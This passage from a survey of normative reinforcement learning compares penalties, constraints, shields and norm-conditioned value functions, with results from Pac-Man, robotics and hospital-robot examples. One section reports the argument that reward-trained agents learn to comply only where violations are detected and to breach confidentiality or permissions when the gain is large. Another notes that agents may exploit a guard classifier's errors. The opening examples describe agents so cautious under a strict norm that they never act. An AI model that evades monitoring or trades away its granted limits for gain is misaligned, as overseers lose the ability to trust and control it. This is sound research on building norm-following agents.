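*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. The car will never leave the garage, however small the risk or urgent the passenger's need to travel, because every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying parked carries none. A hospital robot with a 1 in 10,000 chance of bumping into a patient would likewise stay at the depot. With a weighted sum, a delivery worth 6.561 would justify that risk unless the penalty for a collision were above 65,610.

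Learning makes a strict priority order even harder to use. The agent considers the task only when its actions tie on every norm, and learned estimates rarely tie exactly. Suppose two routes are equally safe, but the robot estimates 0.0002 collisions for one and 0.0003 for the other. It then takes the first route even if the second is much faster. The designer can treat small differences as ties, but the robot then ignores any added violation risk within that tolerance.

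### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tried out penalties and scored the resulting behaviour because they needed a method for environments where convex hull value iteration is infeasible and a strict order would be too rigid. Their version of Pac-Man had a 5 × 18 maze with 55 food pellets, two ghosts, and two power pellets that temporarily let the player eat ghosts. The agent was forbidden to eat ghosts but earned 200 points for each one it ate.

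They scored each combination of penalties with this formula:

ζ = (average score / highest possible score) + Σᵢ b^w(i) × Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the average share of possible violations of norm i that the agent avoids. The rank w(i) is a whole number, higher for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The parameter b sets how strict the ranking is. A very large b gives a strict order, while a b close to 1 makes all norms and the game score count about equally.

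Suppose one agent avoids 99% of violations of the top norm but only 10% of violations of a lower norm, and another avoids 98% and 90%, respectively. With ranks 2 and 1 and b = 10, the first agent gets 99 + 1 = 100 from the norms and the second gets 98 + 9 = 107, so the designer picks the second. The softened ranking here accepts slightly more violations of the top norm in exchange for far fewer of the lower one. With b = 100, the totals are 9,910 and 9,890, so the designer picks the first.

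The researchers used b = 10. For each set of norms, an optimisation program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, with five trained agents per combination. Training one agent took up to about 5 hours on one processor core, so a search could need up to about 2,500 core-hours. The researchers then trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties and tested each in 10,000 games, because the best result in a search tends to be partly luck.

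The deadline in this table is the duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and it outranks the ban. All violations are averages per game:

| Norms | PPO: missed deadlines | PPO: forbidden ghosts eaten | PPO: games won | DQN: missed deadlines | DQN: forbidden ghosts eaten | DQN: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 3.64 | 85% | 0.647 | 3.71 | 84% |
| Eat no ghosts | – | 0.005 | 89% | – | 0.009 | 93% |
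| Eat only blue ghosts | – | 0.024 | 88% | – | 0.053 | 90% |
| Deadline | 0.056 | – | 83% | 0.121 | – | 82% |
| Deadline, eat no ghosts | 0.036 | 1.03 | 82% | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18% |
| Deadline, eat only blue ghosts | 0.048 | 0.400 | 86% | 0.173 | 0.206 | 89% |
| Deadline, eat no ghosts, pause after eating one | 0.033 | 1.10 | 90% | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77% |

In the row "None", the columns show how often agents without norms did what the norms forbid.

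When the deadline and the ban conflicted, agents trained with PPO usually ate one ghost and won. Agents trained with a deep Q-network (DQN) mostly ate no ghosts, missed the deadline in about 41% of games, and won only 18%. The figures imply that in about half of their games, the DQN agents neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points, so the deadline never arrived. They may have stalled or died early.

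This comparison is not entirely fair to DQN, because the researchers had searched for these penalties using PPO. But DQN had also done worse in preliminary tests with hand-picked penalties. It did much better once the norms included a duty to pause, which came with a new set of penalties, so it may be more sensitive to the exact values. That would also explain why, under the set of norms that allowed only blue ghosts, a second choice of penalties more than halved DQN's violations of both norms, to 0.078 and 0.052 per game, while its score fell by about 3%.

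Neufeld and colleagues also tested different values of b on that set of norms. Raising b improved compliance with the deadline only marginally, while violations of the ban rose sharply. To check the search, they returned to the merchant example. The search found different penalties from the linear program, which minimises them, but the merchant learned the same behaviour.

The method worked less well when agents saw the game as images. They learned each norm on its own, but training failed on the sets of norms that combined the deadline with a ban. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between ignoring a ghost and losing points for it at the deadline.

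### The argument that a penalty is only a price

So far the aim has been to find the right penalties. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that no penalty can turn a reward into a norm. They are mainly concerned with AI agents such as those built on language models, but the reasoning also applies to Q-functions. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Training by reward influences an agent only through the reward it assigns to behaviour.
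2. A reward can represent a norm only as a cost for breaking it. It can't remove the violation from the agent's options.
3. An agent that weighs costs against gains will break the norm whenever the gain is larger than the cost.
4. Training imposes the cost only on violations that it detects. An agent that complies only where it would be caught therefore pays no more than one that always complies.

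Baum and colleagues give the example of an email agent that negotiates a deal and must keep its messages confidential. According to them, the norm means that closing the deal is no reason to disclose anything, not that disclosure carries a penalty. Another norm might still justify disclosure, for instance if a message contains a threat to someone's life. A penalty removes this distinction between reasons because it measures the deal, the threat and confidentiality on the same scale.

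Baum and colleagues argue that when developers give a model its norms as text, the text is an input, and how the model responds to it still depends on which responses training rewarded. This holds even though editing the text changes what the model does. The same is true of a norm-conditioned Q-function, Q(s, a; n). The input n determines which penalties apply, and if n is a vector of penalties, it directly specifies the penalty for breaking each norm. The simulated walking robots described earlier support this point, because giving them the rule without a penalty for breaking it was not enough to make them comply. The argument also applies to a per-norm Q-function, since the agent multiplies the function's prediction by a penalty before comparing it with the reward.

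The third step is weaker for an agent with a fixed, bounded reward. If the robot can earn at most 10 per step and γ = 0.9, its discounted future rewards total at most 100. With a penalty of 101 for entering the ward, no delivery can make entering worthwhile if the robot can also stand still without a penalty. Baum and colleagues assume that deployed agents will encounter gains larger than any penalty they learned in training. This is plausible for an agent with open-ended tasks, but a designer can rule it out for a delivery robot whose rewards are known. Even then, the robot still weighs the risk of entering the ward against other losses. A 1% chance of ending up in the ward lowers its expected return by 1.01, so it will accept that risk to avoid a detour that lowers its return by 2.439.

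The fourth step applies more strongly when monitoring is less reliable. A restraining bolt checks every training step, so it misses a violation only if the labels are wrong. Developers can't check everything a language model does this way, so the problem is more serious for language models.

Baum and colleagues' claim is about what training rewards, and they allow that something like a real constraint might still emerge inside a network. The claim doesn't cover supervised training on examples, which attaches no penalty to violations. They also accept using penalties for norms that people mean to weigh against other things, such as speed limits. They object to using penalties that can be outweighed for a core of norms that no gain should override, such as keeping confidences or staying within granted permissions.

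A strict lexicographic order prevents a large gain from overriding a norm. But it fixes the same priorities in every context, practical methods apply it only within a tolerance, and it still accounts only for detected violations. A designer can reduce the first problem by writing exceptions into the violation specification, such as permission to enter the ward with an urgent parcel, but this helps only with exceptions that somebody has thought of.

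### Limits enforced by a moving penalty

Constrained optimisation starts from a limit on violations instead of a penalty. The agent maximises its reward subject to the condition that the expected number of violations, C, stays at or below a limit d. A common way to solve this is to use a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and keep adjusting it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustments. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

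Suppose the hospital allows an average of 0.1 ward entries per trip. With λ at 0, the robot always goes through the ward, so λ rises. Once λ passes 2.439, the robot takes the detour and λ starts to fall. λ ends up close to 2.439, with the robot entering the ward on about one trip in ten. If the reward for delivery doubles during training, λ climbs to about 4.878 and the average number of ward entries returns to the limit.

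This partly answers the price argument, since a gain that appears during training can't outweigh the penalty for long, but λ stops adjusting to new gains once training ends. Baum and colleagues mention Safe RLHF, a method that trains language models under a limit on harmful answers, and describe its multiplier as a shadow price. The limit also applies only to an average, so the robot may still enter the ward on any particular trip. Setting d to 0 brings back the problem of the parked car, because if every trip carries some risk, C stays above 0 and λ keeps rising until the robot stops leaving the depot.

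### Removing actions from the options

A shield is a program that blocks an agent's actions when they might break a constraint. In Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns something similar by watching others shop in a simulated supermarket. It treats an action as obligatory in a state if every demonstrator takes it there, permitted if only some do, and forbidden if none do. It then uses Q-learning to choose among the permitted actions.

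The researchers tested this on the task of walking to the shopping baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, the agent found a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 states in which it had to act, which left it little to learn. It completed the task on nearly every run from the start and broke no norms during or after training. An ordinary Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 training runs to become reliable and broke norms along the way. Because the first agent learns under the restriction, its Q-values also reflect it.

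However, the demonstrations came from a Q-learning agent that had lost 50 points for each violation during its own training, so the method still depended on penalties and earlier violations. It also assumes that the result of every action is certain. If a crowd pushes the robot into a place that no demonstrator visited, the robot has no permitted action there. And some of what it treats as obligatory may only be the demonstrator's habit.

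Norms that depend on past events cause a different problem. Suppose the robot watches other robots at the kitchen door. Those that came through the ward clean their wheels before entering, and the rest go straight in. If the state includes only the robot's position, the robot infers that both actions are permitted, and Q-learning then picks going straight in because it is faster.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, handle chance by removing actions that make compliance too unlikely. The designer writes a condition such as "with a probability of at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal". The algorithm starts from a policy that meets the condition and then improves it in steps:

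1. For each state, compute the probability x(s) of satisfying the formula under the current policy.
2. For each action, compute Y(s, a), the average of x over the states the action can lead to.
3. Keep only the actions for which Y(s, a) is at least the required probability.
4. Among these, switch to the action with the highest Q-value if it improves on the current one.

An action that fails the third step stays excluded however large its reward, so the step differs from a penalty that reward can outweigh. If the hospital required only a 0.999 probability of avoiding a collision, the robot could also leave the depot with a 1 in 10,000 risk of one. However, as with a violation budget, the robot may use up the full 1 in 1,000 risk that this threshold allows.

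The algorithm requires the transition probabilities, and it guarantees only that no single change of action will improve the result. Makarova and Abbas tested it on two small problems, one with four states and one with six. On the six-state problem, it stopped at a policy that met the condition but did not earn the most reward. Adding random choices helped, but in the harder test on that problem, the best setting found the optimal policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

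Once the formula can no longer be satisfied, the algorithm allows every action. The condition therefore gives the robot no guidance after a violation, and the same is true of an instruction in LTL2Action.

### Combining a norm input with a guard

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-part architecture, GRACE, that gives the agent its norms as an input and also blocks forbidden actions. A moral module uses explicit rules to produce a list of permitted types of action. A decision-making module receives this list along with its observations and proposes an action that serves its task. A guard blocks the proposed action if it doesn't fit the list.

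The paper illustrates this with an AI therapist. At first, its only relevant rule is to protect private data. When a patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves, the system does nothing because reporting this would reveal the patient's location. A human adviser says it should have reported the risk because harm was foreseeable, and the moral module adds this as a rule that outranks privacy. The next time, the decision-making module proposes a phone call, and the guard can reject it if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

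In this design, the input lets the agent plan within the rules, and the guard doesn't rely on the agent having learned to follow them. In the earlier Pac-Man experiment with a filter, the agent won far more games once it also had a norm function, which shows the advantage of combining the two over using a guard alone. However, if two rules conflict and neither outranks the other, GRACE leaves the choice to the decision-making module, which may again trade compliance with a rule for success at its task.

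Jahn and colleagues have not yet evaluated the full system. The closest evidence is a test of the earlier version, with the bridge and the drowning people, which covered two obligations on one map. The price argument and GRACE share two authors, Kevin Baum and Felix Jahn, so the argument is not independent support for GRACE.

Penalties can lead to fewer violations than correcting an agent's actions. Neufeld and colleagues compared their Pac-Man agents with two methods that use planning to correct an agent's decisions (policy fixes and OFTEN-DeepRL). Under the ban on eating ghosts, policy fixes had 0.19 violations per game and OFTEN-DeepRL had 0.06, compared with 0.005 for PPO and 0.009 for DQN, both with penalties. When the agents were allowed to eat blue ghosts, all four had between 0.024 and 0.053 violations per game.

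### Norms that removal can enforce

Removal works best when a norm forbids something that a system outside the agent controls. As Baum and colleagues note, an agent without access to a file can't read it. The hospital can similarly lock the ward door to robots. A disclosure that the agent has paraphrased in an otherwise acceptable message is harder to block, because a program first has to recognise it. That program will usually be a trained classifier, which makes errors that an agent under pressure to finish its task may find. Baum and colleagues consider this an easier problem than verifying the agent, because engineers can test the classifier directly and have it refer doubtful cases to a person.

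What the designer has to know in advance depends on the norm:

| Norm for the robot | What a program needs to know to remove the right actions |
|---|---|
| Stay out of the ward | Which actions lead into the ward |
| Clean the wheels between the ward and the kitchen | The norm state as well |
| Keep the risk of a collision below 0.1% per trip | How likely each action is to lead to a collision later |
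| Deliver the medicine before the alarm | When the alarm will sound and how long each route takes |
| Be considerate to patients | How to recognise inconsiderate behaviour |

The deadline shows why obligations are harder to enforce than bans. If the delivery takes five steps and the robot has six left, it may spend one step on something else. After that, the program has to remove every action except driving to the patient. If the program underestimates the route by a step, it intervenes too late to prevent the violation by removing actions.

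Removing forbidden actions also fails in a normative deadlock. If the medicine can reach the patient only through the ward, the program needs a ranking to decide which norm to lift. A crowd can also still push the robot through an open door, so the hospital would need a penalty or another rule to make it leave the ward.

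## One function or many: costs and measured differences

A hospital that expects its norms to change has four options. It can train one norm-conditioned function, one function for each norm, or one function for each set of norms. Or it can keep a single ordinary function and retrain it after every change.

### Counting the functions

Ten norms that can each be on or off form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets:

| Design | Functions needed | What the count leaves out |
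|---|---|---|
| One norm-conditioned function | 1, with a ten-bit input | Training has to cover enough of the 1,024 sets |
| One function per norm | 10, plus one for the task | The predictions hold for only one way of behaving |
| One function per set of norms | 1,024 | Each function needs its own training |
| Retraining after each change | 1 at a time | The robot follows the old norms until training finishes |

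A norm-conditioned function stored as a table saves no resources over one table per norm set, because with the ten bits as an input it has as many entries as 1,024 separate tables. A single function saves resources only if it is a network that shares weights between sets, and the network must then train on enough sets to estimate values for the rest.

If the hospital draws a random set of norms for each training trip, each set comes up about once in 1,024 trips. If it never switches on more than one norm at a time, the network trains on only 11 of the 1,024 sets. Relabelling improves coverage, although Bonin and colleagues showed that badly chosen labels can narrow it. For language models, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proposes an adversary that keeps shifting training towards the preferences the current model serves worst.

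Separate functions avoid this problem but need more training runs. In *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peschl (2021) trained an agent to pursue a goal in a burning warehouse while rescuing lost workers, a norm learned from ten human demonstrations. Each weight on the norm took a separate run of a million steps. At that rate, 1,024 sets of norms would take about a billion steps. The penalty search in the Pac-Man experiments took up to 2,500 core-hours per set, so 1,024 sets would take up to about 2.6 million core-hours. But the hospital would need only three functions if it used just one set of norms by day, one at night and one in emergencies.

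### Networks compared under changing weights

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compares versions of all four designs. Its main test is Minecart, a game in which the agent sees only images, mines two kinds of ore, sells them at a base and tries to save fuel. The weights act as prices, and each of seven regions of weights has a different best policy.

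The conditioned network took the weights as an input. The agent with a set of networks expanded the set as it met new weights. It copied the stored network with the highest predicted total, trained the copy, and kept the copy only if it was the best network for some weights seen so far. A third agent had one network without a weight input and kept training it on the current weights.

The table shows regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's actual return. All three agents learned from a store of varied past trips.

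| Design | Rare changes, whole run | Rare changes, last 250,000 steps | Constant changes, whole run | Constant changes, last 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conditioned network | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.219 | 0.064 |
| Set of networks | 0.191 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| One retrained network | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.430 | 0.319 |

When the weights changed every 50,000 steps, the set of networks eventually performed about as well as the conditioned network but took longer to get there. When the weights drifted constantly, no network in the set had time to converge, so the agent kept old networks whose values were too high. This result isn't evidence against functions that a hospital trains in advance, because the hospital can train each one for as long as necessary.

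Abels and colleagues also tried adding Q-functions that had each learned the best policy for a single objective. This performed poorly, as expected from the misleading sums in the storeroom example.

The conditioned network did well partly because each update used both the current weights and a randomly chosen earlier set. When the researchers trained it on the current weights alone, without the store of varied trips, its regret under rare changes rose from 0.253 to 0.347, compared with 0.324 for the retrained network, also without the store. A norm input therefore doesn't prevent a network from forgetting how to act under earlier norms.

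### Constraint-conditioned policy optimization

Yao and colleagues' constraint-conditioned policy optimization (CCPO) takes a limit ε on the expected cost of violations as input. Because it has only one constraint, it tests whether a function can adapt to a stricter or looser version of the same norm, not to a different norm.

CCPO learns one Q-function for reward and one for cost, and splits each into two lists of M numbers:

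Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε)

The features ψ describe the state and action, and z describes the limit. Since ψ doesn't depend on the limit, data from every limit helps to train it. For a new limit, the network only has to interpolate z, which depends on a single number.

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the error under two assumptions. The first is that the best policy's Q-functions can be split this way, with no entry of ψ larger than K. The second is that each entry of z is a polynomial of degree p in ε, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of at most σ. If the agent collects data under N evenly spaced limits, then with 95% confidence

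error in Q ≤ 1.96 × B(p) × σK√M / N^β(p)

Here B and β depend only on p. Using more training limits reduces the error, and does so faster when p is larger. The amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit has a bound of the same form.

The second assumption can fail even for the delivery robot. If the hospital allows an average of d ward entries per trip, the robot's best expected return is 6.561 + 2.439d for d up to 1, and 9 for any larger d. A polynomial can't reproduce the corner at d = 1, so a polynomial fit has systematic error near it.

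To train the policy, the algorithm computes the best probabilities of actions for each limit, in proportion to

(old probability) × exp[(Q_reward − λQ_cost) / η]

For each limit, it separately calculates λ, a Lagrange multiplier, and η, which controls how far the new probabilities move from the old ones. The policy network then learns to imitate the new probabilities. This lets it train on limits under which the agent has never collected data.

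In the experiments, simulated robots ran between boundaries or circled inside a safe region. They collected data under limits of 20, 40 and 60, and the researchers tested them on 13 limits from 10 to 70. One kind of baseline was a standard algorithm (SAC or DDPG) that received the limit as part of the state. The other combined separately trained policies using weights. For a limit of 25, for example, it weighted the policy for 20 by 0.75 and the policy for 40 by 0.25. For a limit of 10, the weights were 1.5 and −0.5.

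Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the average cost above the limit:

| Task | CCPO | Limit in state, SAC | Limit in state, DDPG | Blend, PPO | Blend, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 711 / 0.59 | 774 / 5.32 | 763 / 2.81 | 638 / 3.11 | 699 / 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 406 / 1.60 | 332 / 12.18 | 449 / 14.48 | 440 / 9.09 | 461 / 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 631 / 0.32 | 694 / 13.24 | 735 / 19.62 | 393 / 0.45 | 381 / 6.55 |
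| Drone-Run | 459 / 0.23 | 356 / 8.66 | 245 / 11.33 | 399 / 9.46 | 462 / 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 661 / 3.13 | 616 / 8.47 | 595 / 23.69 | 636 / 5.16 | 630 / 0.22 |

CCPO exceeded its limits less than the other methods did in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, Ant-Run, the blend of separate TRPO policies exceeded the limits far less than CCPO did and earned only about 5% less reward. Yao and colleagues rank safety before reward, so by their criterion the blend did better on that task.

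When the number of TRPO policies in the blend was doubled from three to six, its average excess cost fell from 16.7 to 12.5, compared with 0.69 for CCPO with three training limits. This comparison left out Ant-Run. Blending is also a poor way to use separate policies, since a mixture of one that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right may hit the obstacle. For a limit of 35, a designer could instead use the policy trained for a limit of 20, which should be safe but may earn less reward.

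The way the methods conditioned on the limit made a large difference. Both baselines that included the limit in the state had the same information as CCPO but exceeded the limit by much more in every task. When the researchers removed CCPO's method of estimating values, its excess cost in Drone-Circle rose from 0.32 to 8.67.

### Comparisons since 2024

Later results on cost limits don't consistently favour a single function. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared an agent that switches between policies with a transformer that takes the limit as an input, both trained on recorded data. At the strictest, middle and loosest settings, the switching agent was safe on 18, 31 and 33 tasks, and the transformer on 11, 19 and 22. But the switching agent sometimes earned little reward when it was safe. On one task at the middle setting, it scored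 0.02 within the limit, while the transformer scored 0.53 at 3.6 times the permitted cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since reported better trade-offs with a single policy that combines a limit input with an adaptive penalty.

For weighted objectives, *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports the strongest recent result for a single policy. It compares its method, D³PO, with others trained for the same number of steps, including C-MORL, which trains a set of policies, and CAPQL, an older method that trains one conditioned policy. The table gives the hypervolume, which is larger when a method finds better and more varied trade-offs. The units differ between rows.

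| Task | D³PO, one policy | CAPQL, one policy | C-MORL, set of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 objectives | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 2.20 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Ant, 2 objectives | 2.88 | 1.11 | 0.59 |
| Ant, 3 objectives | 3.65 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Humanoid, 2 objectives | 4.03 | 1.69 | 2.08 |
| Building control, 9 objectives | 7.77 | 4.29 | 6.38 |

CAPQL and C-MORL each did better on some tasks, so using a single policy can't be the only reason for D³PO's lead. The set of policies might also catch up if trained on more data. According to the paper, the original C-MORL study used six to eight times the stated number of steps.

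*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) gives weaker support from a smaller comparison. It trained one humanoid robot policy with varying reward weights and another with fixed ones, using the same network and training length. The policy with varying weights trained more stably. But the two weighted their rewards differently, so their scores don't show whether one policy can match several specialist policies.

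The older finding that one conditioned network can match or beat separate ones has therefore held up when data is limited and the training method is good. None of these later experiments used duties that follow a violation or norms with deadlines.

### Interference between norms

Interference occurs when training a network for one norm makes it worse at another. Functions that share no weights avoid this, but training one can't improve another. In a shared network, interference shows up as conflict between gradients, which are the directions in which each objective would change the weights. In the D³PO experiments, gradients for different objectives opposed each other in 36–53% of training steps.

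Value functions may be especially vulnerable to gradient conflicts. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) found stronger conflicts in the networks that estimate values than in those that choose actions. One remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) notes that PCGrad works well in practice but has no convergence guarantee, while an alternative, CAGrad, has one but needs more computation.

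A larger network may also help. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) tested value networks on 283 tasks, including robot control and video games. Simply extending a standard algorithm to many tasks lowered its performance. Their network, which takes a learned code for each task as input, matched or beat agents trained on single tasks. Larger versions of it had less frequent gradient conflicts. This weakens the case for separate functions, although the shared network learned from more data in total than any single-task agent.

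Leaving the norm out of the value network's input can make training discourage the best action. PPO and similar methods compare each return with the value network's estimate and make an action more likely if its return is higher. If the ward is banned on half of all days and the input doesn't show which, the network estimates about 7.78 for the depot. On a day with the ban, the detour returns only 6.561, so the update makes the detour less likely even though it is the best choice.

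Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* that, in simple one-step problems, such errors cancel out on average and don't change the final policy, but can repeatedly push learning backwards. In a simulated walking task with varied terrain, giving the value network an index of the terrain raised the average return on new terrain from 90.7 to 155.6 or 190.4, depending on the network's design. The evidence on interference comes mostly from experiments on tasks and terrains.

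### Adding a norm later

An eleventh norm affects the designs differently:

| Design | What the eleventh norm requires |
|---|---|
| One norm-conditioned function | A new input, and training with the norm both on and off |
| One function per norm | One new function, and updates to the others if the robot's behaviour changes |
| One function per set | Up to 1,024 more functions |
| Retraining | One more training run |

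The number of extra functions can be calculated, but the claim that having one function per norm makes new norms easier to add rests on argument. This benefit is limited because the existing functions are out of date once a norm is added, as they still describe the robot's earlier behaviour.

Nauman and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that tasks can be added to a conditioned network. They trained a simulated hand to handle 85 shapes, then tested it on 29 new ones without changing the network. Choosing the best existing task code, with only 300 steps of experience, gave a success rate above 90%. A robot could add a norm in the same way if an existing code produces suitable behaviour, such as taking the detour. If the norm requires a route the robot has never learned, no existing code will help.

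### Interactions between norms

A function for a whole set of norms learns their interactions directly, because it trains with all of them in force. The convergence proof for Q-learning applies to each such function if it is stored as a table, and to a retrained table if training continues long enough after each change. Per-norm functions have a similar proof if they learn from one joint policy. A norm-conditioned network has no such guarantee, and the earlier example with bans on both the ward and the corridor shows how it can go wrong on a combination it never trained on.

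With a weighted sum, the robot's behaviour jumps from one ward entry to none as the penalty passes 2.439, which is hard for a network to represent. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) instead use a smooth formula that gives most importance to the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. They prove that, for problems small enough for tables, each choice of weights then has exactly one best combination of returns, which changes gradually with the weights. This result supports interpolating between weights. For a ban, however, gradual change could mean the robot enters the ward on a shrinking share of trips, when the hospital would prefer it to stop altogether.

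### Tracing an action to a norm

With per-norm functions, an engineer can see which predicted violations made an action unattractive. With a norm-conditioned function, the engineer can switch off one norm in the input and see whether the robot's choice changes. The engineer can run the same test with a separate function for each set of norms, if there is one for the set without that norm, but not with a single retrained function.

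This test can miss norms that forbid the same action. If the robot has wet wheels, both the ward ban and the rule about wet wheels may apply, each with a penalty of 4. Switching off either one raises the value of the ward route from 1 to 5, which is still below the detour's 6.561, so the robot still takes the detour and neither norm seems to matter. Per-norm functions would show a predicted violation of each. Switching norms off in pairs would also reveal the cause, but ten norms would require testing 45 pairs.

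The advantage of per-norm functions here is inferred from their structure. It also depends on accurate predictions, since a function with stale values can predict a violation that the robot would no longer commit.

### Shared networks with separate outputs

A hybrid design uses one network for all norms, which takes the penalties as input and has a separate output for each norm's expected violations. Envelope Q-learning and the conditioned network of Abels and colleagues already have this form, with one output per objective. In D³PO, a shared part of the value network processes the state and the weights, and each output predicts the unweighted return for one objective.

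The outputs need the weights as an input because the weights change what the agent does next. Without that input, the task function in the earlier fork example keeps undervaluing route B after the hospital lifts the ban. A hybrid can learn the route's value with and without the ban while keeping separate outputs for reward and violations. It still needs training on enough combinations of norms, and each new norm needs a new input and a new output.

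Abels and colleagues tested two conditioned networks, both trained on randomly chosen past weights. The network with one output per objective had a regret of 0.288 when the weights changed rarely and 0.278 when they changed constantly. The network that predicted only the weighted total had regrets of 0.338 and 0.435.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, found a less consistent advantage when they trained simulated humanoids to walk with adjustable styles, such as arm swing and step width. All their policies and value networks took the weights as an input. Some agents learned one value for the weighted total, while others learned a value for each objective and combined the results later. The researchers then raised the weight on one style at a time and measured how strongly that style and the others changed:

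| Simulator | Values learned | Change in the chosen style | Change in other styles | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | One total | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.316 |
| ProtoMotions | One per objective | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| MimicKit | One total | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.238 |
| MimicKit | One per objective | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.298 |

Separate value functions reduced side effects in both simulators, but in ProtoMotions they also cut the hypervolume by about two thirds and the task reward by nearly half. D³PO also combines its objectives late, yet it had the largest hypervolume in its own tests, so the benefit of combining late depends on the task or on other parts of the method.

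Some of the side effects that Huang and colleagues measured may be correct behaviour. The weights they used sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. Penalties for norms need not sum to one, so a tester could raise the penalty for entering the ward and leave the rest unchanged. Even then, a robot that avoids the ward may rightly use the corridor more often.

Results are also mixed on whether a shared network should have a separate output for each context. On nine humanoid tasks, Nauman and colleagues got better results from a task code as an input than from separate outputs, at every network size they tried. On 16 video games, the best value network that Liu and colleagues tested had a separate output for each environment. It improved the overall score on new levels by 40.8% over a network without the environment index, while their other design that used the index improved it by 21.2%.
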